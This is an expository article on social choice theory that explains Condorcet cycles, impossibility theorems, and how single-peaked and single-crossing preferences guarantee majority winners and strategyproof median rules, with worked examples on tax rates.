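# Single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable preferences: what they guarantee and how they are detected

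## What can go wrong when a majority decides, and what is a domain restriction?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. A majority vote between two options gives a clear answer unless it ends in a tie. With three or more options, one majority can prefer a to b, another b to c, and yet another c to a, so that none of the three beats both of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785. Single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable preferences are three kinds of structure in voters' rankings that make such cycles impossible. Economists introduced all three between 1948 and the 1970s. Computer scientists began to study them seriously after 2007, because some voting problems that are very hard in general become easy when the votes have such a structure.

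### Elections and the majority relation

An *election* is a set of candidates together with one vote per voter, and a *vote* is one voter's ranking of all the candidates, without ties. Many papers call the collection of votes a "profile". Candidates can be people or other options, such as the tax rates a parliament chooses among. The number of candidates is m and the number of voters is n. The vote a b c ranks a first, b second and c last.

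The *majority relation* puts candidate a above candidate b when more voters rank a above b than b above a. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other candidate in these pairwise contests, and a *weak Condorcet winner* beats or ties every other. An election has at most one Condorcet winner but may have several weak ones. Puppe and Slinko (2025), in *Condorcet Domains*, trace pairwise contests back to Ramon Llull in the 13th century.

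The smallest election that goes wrong has three voters and three candidates:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | c | a |
| c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, voters 1 and 2 rank b above c, and voters 2 and 3 rank c above a. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority relation is not a ranking. Whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate: if a wins, voters 2 and 3 prefer c; if b wins, voters 1 and 3 prefer a; if c wins, voters 1 and 2 prefer b. Each voter can rank three candidates in six ways, so three voters can produce 216 elections, 12 of which contain a cycle.

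A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the majority votes. Puppe and Slinko take three voters with the rankings a b c d, b c d a and c d a b, and hold a series of majority votes in which the loser drops out each time. First b eliminates c, then a eliminates b, and finally d eliminates a and wins, although all three voters rank c above d. A Condorcet winner would win every such series, whatever its order.

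Cycles are rare in large public elections. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) reports that earlier checks of hundreds of ranked-choice elections had found only one without a Condorcet winner, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis. Voters there could rank only three of the five candidates, so fuller ballots might have removed the cycle. The paper documents a second cycle in Oakland, California, where voters could rank all three candidates. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 votes to 12,165, Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. If 25 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had reversed that preference, the cycle would have disappeared. The rarity of past cycles doesn't guarantee that the next election will avoid one, but certain conditions on the votes can.

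### Two impossibility theorems

One response to the cycle is to look for a better rule than pairwise majority. For two candidates and an odd number of voters, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule that always names one winner, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and never makes a candidate lose by gaining support. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives a proof. For three or more candidates, two theorems limit what any rule can do.

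Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with more than two candidates, no method of turning votes into a collective ranking satisfies all five of these conditions. The method must work for every combination of votes. It must always return a ranking, which may have ties but no cycles. It must rank a above b whenever every voter does, and its ranking of a and b must depend only on how the voters rank those two. It must also have no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. Pairwise majority voting fails only because it sometimes returns a cycle.

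The second theorem, by Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975), concerns rules that elect a single winner. A rule is *strategyproof* when no voter can get a winner she truly prefers by submitting a false vote. If there are more than two candidates and each can win under some combination of votes, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects the favourite of one fixed voter.

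Both theorems assume that any ranking may occur. Arrow defended this assumption by arguing that someone who designs a rule without knowing the voters' tastes has to allow for every possible ranking. But sometimes the designer does know something about those tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of people who must divide a pie and who each care only about the size of their own slice. A rule for this group doesn't need to handle rankings in which someone prefers a smaller slice for themselves.

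### Two meanings of a domain restriction

A *domain restriction* is a condition that admits only some elections, or only some votes, as possible. The three restrictions at issue here are these:

- Votes are *single-peaked* when the candidates have a left-to-right order, the *axis*, such that every voter likes candidates less and less on moving away from her favourite in either direction.
- Votes are *single-crossing* when the voters have an order such that, for any two candidates, the supporters of one all stand to the left of the supporters of the other.
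- Votes are *group-separable* when the candidates form a tree of groups, each splitting into two smaller ones, and every voter ranks one half of each group entirely above the other half.

"Domain" has two meanings, and the difference affects what the theorems prove. Puppe and Slinko, like most economists, mean a set of allowed votes. Each voter picks a vote from the set, and any combination of picks is a possible election. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, mean a set of allowed elections, which is more general.

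Single-peakedness comes in both versions. If the axis is fixed in advance as a, b, c, a vote with b last is not allowed, because it ranks both ends of the axis above the middle. The allowed votes are a b c, b a c, b c a and c b a, and each ballot can be checked without looking at the others. Three voters can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the 216 elections. In the other version, an election counts as single-peaked when *some* axis fits all its votes. With three candidates, this holds exactly when at least one candidate is last in nobody's vote, and 168 of the 216 elections qualify. No list of allowed votes can express this second condition. Any vote taken alone is single-peaked on some axis, for instance its own order, so the list would have to contain all six votes and would allow the cycle again.

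The first version suits cases where the order is public knowledge, as with tax rates. The second suits an analyst who has a set of votes and wants to find out whether they share an unannounced order. Other restrictions exist only in the second form. The Encyclopedia gives the example of three voters, at least two of whom always submit the same vote. Any ranking may occur, but there is never a cycle, because the majority relation is the same as the shared vote.

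### Restrictions that survive deletion

Voters may abstain and candidates may withdraw, so it matters whether a restriction still holds for those who remain. A *subelection* is what remains of an election after deleting some voters, some candidates, or both. A condition is *hereditary* if, whenever an election satisfies it, every subelection does too. All three conditions above are hereditary, because the same axis, order of voters or tree of groups still works once the deleted voters or candidates are removed from it.

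Having a Condorcet winner is not hereditary. Elkind and colleagues show this with four votes: a b c, a b c, b c a and c a b. Candidate a beats b by three to one and ties with c, so a is a weak Condorcet winner. Deleting the first voter leaves a three-voter cycle with no weak Condorcet winner. If a third a b c voter is added to the original four votes, a beats b by four to one and c by three to two, but deleting two of the three a b c voters brings back the cycle. Deleting a candidate can also remove the winner. If a candidate d is ranked first in every vote of the cycle, d is the Condorcet winner, but deleting d leaves the cycle among a, b and c.

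If a hereditary condition guarantees a Condorcet winner, it also rules out majority cycles. When that winner is removed, the remaining candidates still satisfy the condition, so they have a Condorcet winner of their own, who is ranked second. Repeating this step produces a complete ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority. Hereditariness also lets us prove that an election lacks a structure by examining only a small part of it. If three votes over three candidates are not single-peaked, no larger election that contains them is single-peaked.

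### Why lying does not help where a Condorcet winner exists

The *Condorcet rule* elects the Condorcet winner. It is defined only for elections that have one, and on these it is strategyproof. Suppose that a wins when everybody is truthful, and that one voter who prefers b to a submits a different vote to get b elected. Since a beats b in the truthful election, a majority of voters rank a above b, and the liar is not among them. Their votes don't change, so a still beats b, and b cannot be the Condorcet winner. The same argument applies to a group of liars who all prefer b to a.

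The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not contradict this, because it concerns rules that must handle every election. The Condorcet rule gives no winner in some elections, and the proof that lying does not help assumes that a Condorcet winner exists both before and after the lie. Take the votes a b c, b c a and c b a, which are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. Candidate b wins. If the third voter, whose favourite is c, submits c a b instead, the result is the three-voter cycle, which has no Condorcet winner. If the bylaws then use a fallback rule that elects c, the third voter has gained by lying. When the axis is fixed in advance, officials can reject the vote c a b because it is not single-peaked on that axis. When any axis is allowed, the restriction is harder to enforce, because every ballot is single-peaked on some axis and officials cannot reject one without looking at the others.

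Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly proved that, with an odd number of voters, the Condorcet rule is the only non-dictatorial strategyproof rule on the set of all elections with a Condorcet winner that lets every candidate win. Smaller domains leave more freedom, and Elkind and colleagues describe a whole family of strategyproof rules for the single-peaked domain with a fixed axis. Not every restriction helps. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015) proves that if the domain contains only the elections in which no candidate is ranked below the same rival by every voter, then every strategyproof rule with at least three possible winners is a dictatorship, as on the unrestricted domain.

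### Odd and even numbers of voters

Results in this field are simplest when the number of voters, n, is odd. Each voter ranks the candidates without ties, so a majority always prefers one candidate in a pair to the other. If the majority relation has no cycle, it ranks all the candidates, and the one at the top is the Condorcet winner.

With an even number of voters, majority comparisons can tie, and these ties need not be transitive. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates c a b and another ranks them b c a. These votes are single-peaked on the axis b, c, a. Candidate a ties with b and b ties with c, but both voters rank c above a. Candidates b and c are both weak Condorcet winners, so a rule that must name one winner has to break the tie.

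Puppe and Slinko show that if a list of allowed votes never produces a cycle of strict victories with an odd number of voters, it never produces one with an even number either. Suppose an election with an even number of voters had such a cycle. The two sides of each contest differ by an even number, so every victory in the cycle has a margin of at least two. If we add one more voter who copies a vote already present, each margin falls by at most one and every victory stands. The cycle then appears in an election with an odd number of voters, which is impossible. For this reason, papers often state a theorem only for odd numbers of voters, with little loss of generality.

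### Distance between votes, and what counts as a hard problem

Real votes rarely fit a structure perfectly, so it helps to measure how far apart two votes are. The *swap distance*, or Kendall tau distance, is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turns one vote into the other. It equals the number of pairs of candidates that the two voters rank in opposite order. Turning a b c into b c a takes two swaps, and turning it into its reverse, c b a, takes three. With m candidates the largest possible distance is m(m − 1)/2. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance from a vote to the nearest member of a domain to measure how well the domain covers all possible opinions. In the three-voter cycle, a single swap, from c a b to c b a, makes the whole election single-peaked.

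Some questions about elections also take much more computation than others. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* when its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Computing the majority relation takes polynomial time, with roughly n times m² steps. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any *NP-hard* problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. Finding the winner under John Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. The rule selects the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to all the votes, and the obvious method is to try every ranking. Five candidates have 120 possible rankings, and 20 candidates have about 2.4 billion billion.

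A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* when an algorithm solves it quickly as long as a particular quantity stays small, however large the rest of the input is. Kemeny's rule is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. With five candidates, for example, an algorithm can handle a million voters quickly by counting the pairwise preferences once and then scoring the 120 possible rankings.

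## When are preferences single-peaked, and why does the median voter then decide?

Suppose a parliament must choose an income tax rate. A member whose favourite rate is 20% may prefer 10% to 30% or the other way round, but it would be odd if 70% were her second choice and 40% her third. The Scottish economist Duncan Black built a theory of committee decisions on this observation in 1948. He expected a graph of how much a voter likes each rate, with the rates in order, to have one peak and fall away on both sides of it.

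Kenneth Arrow found the same condition independently and discussed it in the book containing his impossibility theorem. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's other requirements and never produces a cycle. According to *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019), Arrow saw single-peakedness as a kind of similarity. The voters disagree about which option is best, but they judge the options along the same dimension.

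### Three ways to state the condition

In Black's version of the definition, candidates lie on a fixed axis, and a voter ranks b above a whenever b lies between her favourite and a. This condition only compares candidates on the same side of her favourite. A voter whose favourite rate is 20% may therefore rank 60% above 10%, as long as she ranks everything between 20% and 60% above 60%.

In Arrow's version, a single-peaked vote has no valleys. A vote has a valley at b if b lies between a and c on the axis and the voter ranks both a and c above b. In a third version, the voter's top t candidates form an interval on the axis for every t.

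The three versions pick out the same votes. Elkind and colleagues prove this in a loop:

1. Suppose a vote satisfies Black's version but has a valley at b, with a to the left and c to the right. The favourite is not b, so it lies on one side of b, say the left. Then b lies between the favourite and c, and the voter must rank b above c, which contradicts the valley.
2. Suppose a vote has no valley but its top t candidates leave a gap. Some candidate in the gap lies between two of the top t, and the voter ranks both of them above it. That is a valley.
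3. Suppose the top t candidates always form an interval, and let b lie between the favourite and a. Read the vote from the top down to a. These candidates include the favourite and a, so they also include b, and the voter ranks b above a.

On the axis a, b, c, d, e, f, g, the vote d e f c b g a is single-peaked, because each candidate after the first is immediately to the left or right of the interval formed by those ranked above it. The vote c e d b f a g is not, because d lies between its top two candidates, c and e. If d and e trade places on the axis, both votes become single-peaked.

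To test a vote, we only need to check three neighbouring candidates at a time. Suppose the vote has a valley at b between a and c, and another candidate x stands between a and b. If the voter ranks x above b, then x, b and c form a narrower valley. If she ranks x below b, then a, x and b form a narrower valley. Repeating this step eventually gives a valley among three neighbours.

The interval version also implies that only the candidates at the two ends of the axis can come last in any vote. If three candidates each come last in someone's vote, no axis fits. When the axis is unknown, an algorithm can recover it from the votes.

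### The median voter theorem

If an odd number n of voters are ordered from left to right by their favourites, the median voter is number (n + 1)/2. Her favourite, c, is the Condorcet winner by Black's theorem.

Candidate c wins a majority against any candidate a to its left because the median voter and everyone after her in the line have their favourite at c or to the right of it. For each of them, c is either the favourite or lies between the favourite and a, so they all prefer c to a. These (n + 1)/2 voters are a majority. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers candidates to the right of c.

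If five members of parliament favour tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, 30% wins. It beats 40% by three votes to two, because the members who favour 10% and 20% also prefer 30% to 40%, and it beats 20% by the same margin. If the last member's favourite rises from 60% to 90%, 30% still wins.

The theorem guarantees that a Condorcet winner exists, but a voting rule may not select it. Suppose two members favour 10%, one favours 30% and two favour 50%. If each member votes only for their favourite, 10% and 50% tie for first place and 30% comes last, although 30% would beat either of the others three to two in a pairwise vote.

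With an even number of voters there are two middle voters, and the weak Condorcet winners are their favourites and all the candidates in between. Elkind and colleagues give an example with the axis a, b, c, d, e and six voters whose favourites are a, a, b, d, d and e. The weak Condorcet winners are b, c and d, even though c is nobody's favourite. Weymark (2011) reports in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black's solution was to let one of the voters break ties.

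The theorem doesn't carry over to options that differ in several respects, such as packages that set both a tax rate and a defence budget. Elkind and colleagues place three voters and three candidates on a plane so that the voters' rankings by distance form the three-voter cycle. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) prove a weaker result for several dimensions. Under certain conditions, no rival can defeat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the votes to win.

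### From a winner to a complete ranking

Single-peakedness is hereditary, so with an odd number of voters the winner-removal argument from the previous section yields a complete majority ranking. A direct proof shows more clearly what prevents a cycle.

Suppose a majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z and a majority prefers z to x. One of the three candidates lies between the other two on the axis. Rotating the labels leaves the cycle unchanged, so we can call the middle candidate y. Any two majorities of the same voters share a voter, so some voter prefers z to x and x to y. She ranks y last of the three, so her preferences have a valley at y.

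With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority relation intransitive, as with the votes c a b and b c a in the previous section. But if x strictly beats y and y strictly beats z, then x still strictly beats z. Otherwise at least half of the voters would prefer z to x. Any half of the voters overlaps with any strict majority, so the argument from the odd case would again produce a voter with a valley.

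The majority ranking need not match any voter's own ranking. Take three votes that are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | c | b |
| c | d | a |
| d | a | d |

No voter submitted the majority ranking, b c a d, because the median voter changes as winners are removed. Voter 2 has the median favourite at first, but voters 1 and 3 outvote her when only a and d remain. This cannot happen when votes are single-crossing, because one voter's ranking then always matches the majority's.

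The majority ranking b c a d is single-peaked on the axis, and the same is true of the majority ranking for every odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Let w be the Condorcet winner, and let x lie between w and y. Since w is the median favourite, a majority of voters have their favourite at w or on the opposite side of w from y. Each of them ranks x above y, so x beats y.

### Which rules leave no reason to lie

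The Condorcet rule is strategyproof wherever a Condorcet winner always exists, so electing the median favourite is strategyproof for single-peaked votes with odd n. If a rule elects the average favourite instead, voters can gain by misreporting. Suppose three voters favour 10%, 20% and 40%, so the average is about 23%. The third voter can claim to favour 90%, which moves the average to 40%.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the strategyproof rules that treat voters alike and are efficient, meaning that they never elect a candidate when every voter prefers the same other one. Each of these rules takes the n reported favourites, adds n − 1 points fixed in advance, often called "phantom voters", and elects the median of all 2n − 1 values.

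For the three voters who favour 10%, 20% and 40%, the choice of the two fixed points gives these results:

| Fixed points | All five values in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100% | 0, 10, 20, 40, 100 | 20% (the ordinary median) |
| 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 10, 20, 40 | 10% (the lowest favourite) |
| 100%, 100% | 10, 20, 40, 100, 100 | 40% (the highest favourite) |
| 25%, 25% | 10, 20, 25, 25, 40 | 25% |

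In the last row, the voter who favours 20% would like a lower result. If she reports 0%, the five values are 0, 10, 25, 25 and 40, and the median is still 25%. If she reports a rate above 25%, the result either stays the same or rises, and a rise is worse for her. The same holds for every voter and every choice of fixed points. Exaggerating in the direction a voter wants leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a value on the other side of the result cannot bring it closer to her favourite.

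The fixed points can also bring the result closer to the average. Elkind and colleagues describe a rule that spaces them evenly along the scale, so with three voters they are at one third and two thirds. If two voters favour 0% and one favours 100%, the ordinary median is 0%, while this rule gives 33⅓%, the same as the average.

Having n − 1 fixed points makes the rule efficient. If all n voters favour rates above some value, n of the 2n − 1 numbers lie above it, and so does the median. The result therefore never falls outside the range of the voters' favourites. Weymark gives the version that does not require efficiency, which has n + 1 fixed points. For example, with three voters and all four fixed points at 30%, the result is 30% whatever the voters report, so the rule is strategyproof but ignores everybody. If a rule may also treat voters differently, its description needs 2ⁿ numbers,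 one for each subset of the voters.

Moulin considered only rules that depend solely on each voter's favourite. Later work showed that every efficient strategyproof rule on the single-peaked domain has this property, so the assumption is unnecessary. The theorem still needs an axis fixed in advance. Barberà and colleagues cite a result by Elizabeth Penn, John Patty and Sean Gailmard that protection against lying by groups fails when each election may have its own axis.

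### How many votes fit one axis

The interval version of the definition lets us write down every single-peaked vote from worst to best. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the axis, the second-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one candidate is left, who takes first place. This takes m − 1 choices between left and right, and different choices give different votes, so 2^(m−1) votes fit an axis with m candidates. *Biprofile Deviation Logic* (2026) uses this one-to-one correspondence between strings of choices and votes to shorten a computer's search for profitable lies.

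The eight votes that are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d are a b c d, b a c d, b c a d, b c d a, c b a d, c b d a, c d b a and d c b a. Candidates a and d are each ranked first in one vote, and b and c in three each. With 20 candidates, 524,288 of the about 2.4 billion billion possible rankings are single-peaked on a given axis.

A single vote also fits 2^(m−1) axes, so we learn little about the axis from one vote. We can build each of these axes by starting with the voter's favourite and adding the other candidates in the order of her vote, placing each one at the left or right end of the row so far. Two opposite votes, such as a b c d and d c b a, leave only two axes, which are these two orders.

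### Arrow's weaker condition

The direct proof of transitivity uses only three candidates at a time, so it doesn't require one axis for all of them. Arrow noticed this and proposed the weaker condition that every triple of candidates contains one that no voter ranks last among the three. Each triple then has its own axis, and these axes need not combine into a single one.

Two votes can satisfy Arrow's condition without being single-peaked on any axis. In the votes a b c d and b d c a, candidate b is never last among a, b and c, among a, b and d, or among b, c and d, and c is never last among a, c and d. Candidates a and d each come last in one vote, so they would have to be the ends of the axis. The top two candidates in each vote would have to be neighbours, so b would have to be next to both a and d, which leaves no place for c. An election with an odd number of voters that satisfies Arrow's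 condition still has a transitive majority relation, although there may be no axis on which to find a median voter.

*Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (Markström, Riis and Zhou, 2024) traces how economists and mathematicians worked out the structure of such lists of votes. If a list satisfies Arrow's condition and no vote can be added without breaking it, the list always has 2^(m−1) votes, as many as Black's. Counting two lists as the same if they differ only in the candidates' names, there are 2 such lists for four candidates, 6 for five and 40 for six, and Black's is one of them in each case. A computer search by Markström and colleagues found 1,066,496 for nine.

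### What singles out the single-peaked domain

Economists use Black's version far more than the others, and Puppe (2016), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, gives a reason. Start with any list of allowed votes that guarantees a transitive majority relation for every odd number of voters. Suppose the list also has these three properties:

- Every candidate comes first in at least one vote.
- The list contains two votes that are exact opposites.
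- Any allowed vote can turn into any other through swaps of neighbouring candidates, one at a time, without leaving the list.

Then all the votes on the list are single-peaked on the same axis, and either of the two opposite votes gives that axis. The list need not contain every vote that is single-peaked on it.

Puppe shows with four candidates that the theorem fails if any one of the three properties is missing. Without the first, a list can have nine votes, one more than the single-peaked list, but some candidate is then nobody's favourite. The second rules out, for example, the list of all votes that put b first or second and do not put c last among a, c and d. That list has eight votes and satisfies Arrow's condition, but no single axis fits it. The third rules out societies split into camps, such as one where each voter ranks either a and b above c and d, or c and d above a and b.

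Puppe considers the third property the most demanding. It assumes that opinions differ only gradually from one to the next, which may not be true of a divided society. The theorem also requires a transitive majority for every possible combination of allowed votes, while a real committee needs one only for the combination its members actually cast. Puppe therefore calls the result a conditional defence of single-peakedness.

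Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, give a more recent characterisation based on strategyproofness. On a line, there are two of what they call extreme rules, one electing the leftmost reported favourite and the other the rightmost. They prove that if every candidate is first in some allowed vote, both rules are strategyproof exactly when all allowed votes are single-peaked on that line.

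Under these rules, a voter can gain by misreporting her favourite if her preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose she ranks a tax rate of 30% first, 10% second and 20% last, so her ranking has a valley at 20%, and everybody else favours 20%. The rule that elects the lowest favourite gives 20%. If she claims that 10% is her favourite, the rule gives 10%, which she prefers. The proof of the theorem constructs such a situation from any vote with a valley.

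The theorem also covers candidates arranged in a tree instead of a line. Each extreme rule then corresponds to one of the tree's end points. It takes the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the reported favourites, and elects the candidate in that part who is closest to that end point.

### Trees

Gabrielle Demange introduced preferences that are single-peaked on a tree in 1982. The candidates are points in a connected network without cycles, such as possible sites for a hospital on a branching road. A vote is single-peaked on the tree if, for every t, the top t candidates form a connected part of it. Ordinary single-peaked preferences are the special case in which the tree is a line.

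Trees can admit far more votes than lines. In a star, each of the other candidates is joined only to the central one. A vote fits the star exactly when it ranks the central candidate first or second, with the others in any order. With eight candidates, 10,080 votes fit a star, compared with 128 for a line.

When preferences are single-peaked on a tree and the number of voters is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner. Starting from any candidate, we can keep moving to a neighbour that a majority prefers to the current candidate. We can never go back along an edge, and the tree has no cycles, so we must end at a candidate c who beats all of its neighbours. If d is a more distant candidate and x is the first candidate after c on the path to d, then a majority prefers c to x. None of these voters can have a valley at x, so they all rank x above d, and therefore c above d.

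When preferences are single-peaked on a tree rather than a line, the majority relation may not rank the candidates below the winner. The previous section placed a candidate d at the top of all three votes of the Condorcet cycle. Those votes fit a star with d at its centre, and d wins, but the other three candidates still form a cycle. If d withdraws, only the cycle remains, so single-peakedness on a tree is not hereditary. Demange proved that every tree except a line allows such a cycle. She also showed that the condition can't be relaxed for a given tree, because if any vote that doesn't fit the tree is also allowed, some election made up of allowed votes has no Condorcet winner.

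### Single-caved votes and circles

Voters who must decide where to build a polluting factory may each want it as far from home as possible. Such votes are *single-caved*, or single-dipped, meaning that each voter has a worst point on the axis and, on either side of it, prefers options further away. Reversing every vote gives a single-peaked election and reverses every majority comparison, so the majority relation is still transitive when n is odd.

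With single-dipped preferences, by contrast, every voter's favourite is one of the two ends of the axis. The winner is whichever end more voters prefer, so a location in the middle never wins. Strategyproof rules can only choose between the two ends. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) describes the strategyproof rules when a rule may also return both ends together. The description relies only on all favourites being at the ends, and it fails if the domain admits even one vote whose favourite lies in between.

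Some disputes involve both kinds of voter. For example, some people want a new school close to home, and others want it far away because of the noise. If we bend the axis and join its two ends, all of these votes are single-peaked on the resulting circle. This means that we can cut the circle at some point, possibly a different one for each voter, so that the vote is single-peaked on the line we get. Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner introduced this condition in 2020. Days of the week and hours of the day form circles of this kind.

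None of the guarantees carries over to circles in general. With three candidates, every vote fits the circle, including the three votes of the Condorcet cycle. Peters and Lackner proved that for any number of candidates, every possible pattern of majority victories can arise from votes on a circle. If every candidate can win, only dictatorships are strategyproof, even when the only votes allowed list the candidates in order around the circle, clockwise or anticlockwise, from some starting candidate. Faliszewski and colleagues note that any network containing a circle allows elections without a Condorcet winner. *A family of Condorcet domains that are single-peaked on a circle* (2023) constructs some smaller sets of allowed votes that do guarantee a transitive majority.

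## What are single-crossing preferences, and how do they differ from single-peaked ones?

Single-peakedness is about ordering the candidates, while the single-crossing condition is about ordering the voters. An election is *single-crossing* if the voters can be lined up so that, for any two candidates a and b, everyone who prefers a to b is on one side of everyone who prefers b to a. Along this line, each pair of candidates changes places at most once, although different pairs may do so at different points. If we write the votes as columns in this order and trace each candidate's position from column to column, any two traces cross at most once.

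### Voting on an income tax

The single-crossing condition comes from the theory of taxation. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) asked which income tax would be best for a society, not which one its members would vote for. In his model, everyone has the same tastes for consumption and free time, but more skilled people earn the same income in fewer hours. He assumed that the longer people work, the more extra consumption they need to make up for working 1% more. If two people have the same income and consumption, the less skilled one works longer, so she needs more extra consumption to make up for raising her income by 1%. This holds at every level of income and consumption, so the two people's indifference curves, which join the combinations each person likes equally well, cross at most once.

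Thomas Romer in 1975 and Roberts (1977), in *Voting over income tax schedules*, studied majority decisions on a tax with a single rate that pays for an equal grant to everyone. According to *Politics and Income Taxes* (Berliant and Boyer, 2022), voters' preferences in these models are single-crossing but not single-peaked.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three tax rates, 10%, 40% and 70%, pay for yearly grants of 2, 8 and 13 thousand pounds. Three voters could earn 100, 22 and 10 thousand pounds, and each would need at least 12 thousand after tax to make working worthwhile. The table gives each voter's income after tax, including the grant and minus 12 thousand if she works:

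| Possible earnings | 10% tax | 40% tax | 70% tax | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 56 | 31 | 10%, 40%, 70% |
| 22 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 13 | 70%, 10%, 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 70%, 40%, 10% |

The middle earner works at tax rates of 10% and 40%, but at 70% she stops and lives on the grant. She likes 40% least, so her preferences are not single-peaked when the rates run from low to high. No other axis makes the votes single-peaked either, because each rate comes last in one vote.

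The votes are still single-crossing in order of earnings. Raising the rate gives every voter the same increase in the grant, but voters who could earn more lose more in earnings. So if one voter prefers the higher rate, everyone with lower possible earnings must prefer it too. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti 2009) gives a similar example from war. If a strong army would rather give up much territory and probably avoid war than give up little and probably fight, a weaker army, which expects less from fighting, should prefer that too.

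Roberts called his condition "hierarchical adherence", and other economists introduced similar ones under other names, such as Paul Rothstein's "order restriction" (1990, 1991). Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that the earlier conditions either imply or are equivalent to one general single-crossing condition, which uses only the voters' rankings.

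General tax schedules can differ at every level of income, and with so many dimensions Berliant and Boyer do not expect a Condorcet winner. Gans and Smart have a result for more general schedules, but it compares two schedules across all distributions of pre-tax income. Berliant and Boyer object that some of these distributions cannot arise when people adjust how much they work in response to the tax. They also report limited success in explaining actual taxes with the single-rate model's well-known prediction that taxes rise with the gap between average and median income.

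### The representative voter theorem

If an odd number n of voters are arranged in a single-crossing order, the majority ranking is the same as the full ranking of the median voter, who is number (n + 1)/2 in that order.

To prove this, take any two candidates a and b, where the median voter prefers a. The voters who prefer b all stand on one side of her, so everyone on her other side agrees with her. Together with her they number (n + 1)/2, a majority, so a beats b. This holds for every pair, so the majority relation matches her ranking and cannot contain a cycle.

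In the tax example, the middle earner ranks 70% first, 10% second and 40% last. The majority ranking is the same, with each pairwise vote decided two to one.

*Representative Voter Theorems* (Rothstein, 1991) uses the term *representative voter* for a voter whose strict preferences are all shared by the majority. Single-peaked elections need not have one. In the previous section's example, with the votes a b c d, b c d a and c b a d, no voter held the majority ranking, so by the theorem no order of those three voters is single-crossing.

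When candidates withdraw, the median voter in a single-peaked election may change, but in a single-crossing election the voters stay in the same order, so the same median voter decides among whichever candidates remain.

With an even number of voters there are two median voters. If both rank a above b, so does everyone on one side of them. Together these voters form a majority, so a beats b. If the medians disagree, the voters split exactly in half between them, and a and b tie. One candidate therefore beats another exactly when both medians prefer it, so strict victories never form a cycle. Each median's favourite is a weak Condorcet winner. If the medians share a favourite, that candidate beats every other.

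There can be other weak winners. If the two median voters rank the candidates a b c and c b a, all three candidates tie with one another. As with single-peaked votes, ties need not be transitive.

### Voters on a tree

The theorem also holds when the voters are arranged on a tree instead of a line. A vote collection is *single-crossing on a tree* if its voters can be arranged as the points of a tree (a connected network without cycles) so that, for every pair of candidates, the supporters of each form a connected part of the tree. If the number of voters is odd, a majority decides each pair, and each of these majorities is a connected part of the tree. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and connected parts of a tree that overlap two by two have a point in common. The voter at that point agrees with every majority decision, so her ranking is the majority ranking.

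Elkind and colleagues give an example with the votes a b c d, a c b d, a b d c and b a c d. The first voter is at the centre of a star, and each of the other votes differs from hers by one swap of neighbouring candidates. Her ranking is the majority ranking, although the number of voters is even.

If she leaves, the other three votes are no longer single-crossing on any tree. One of the three would have to stand between the other two, but each ranks some pair differently from both of the others. The condition is therefore not hereditary. The majority ranking is still a b c d, but no remaining voter holds it. Preferences that are single-peaked on a tree of candidates, by contrast, guarantee only a Condorcet winner.

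### How many different votes fit, and in what order

A single-crossing election with m candidates can have any number of voters, but at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different votes. Each time the vote changes along the line of voters, at least one pair of candidates changes places, and no pair does so twice. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the vote can change at most that many times.

This bound can be reached for every m. With five candidates, we can start with a b c d e and move a down one place at a time until it is last, then move b down to the place above a, and continue until the vote is e d c b a. The ten swaps give 11 different votes, counting the first. By comparison, 16 votes are single-peaked on an axis with five candidates. With 20 candidates, a single-crossing profile can have at most 191 different votes, while 524,288 votes are single-peaked on a given axis.

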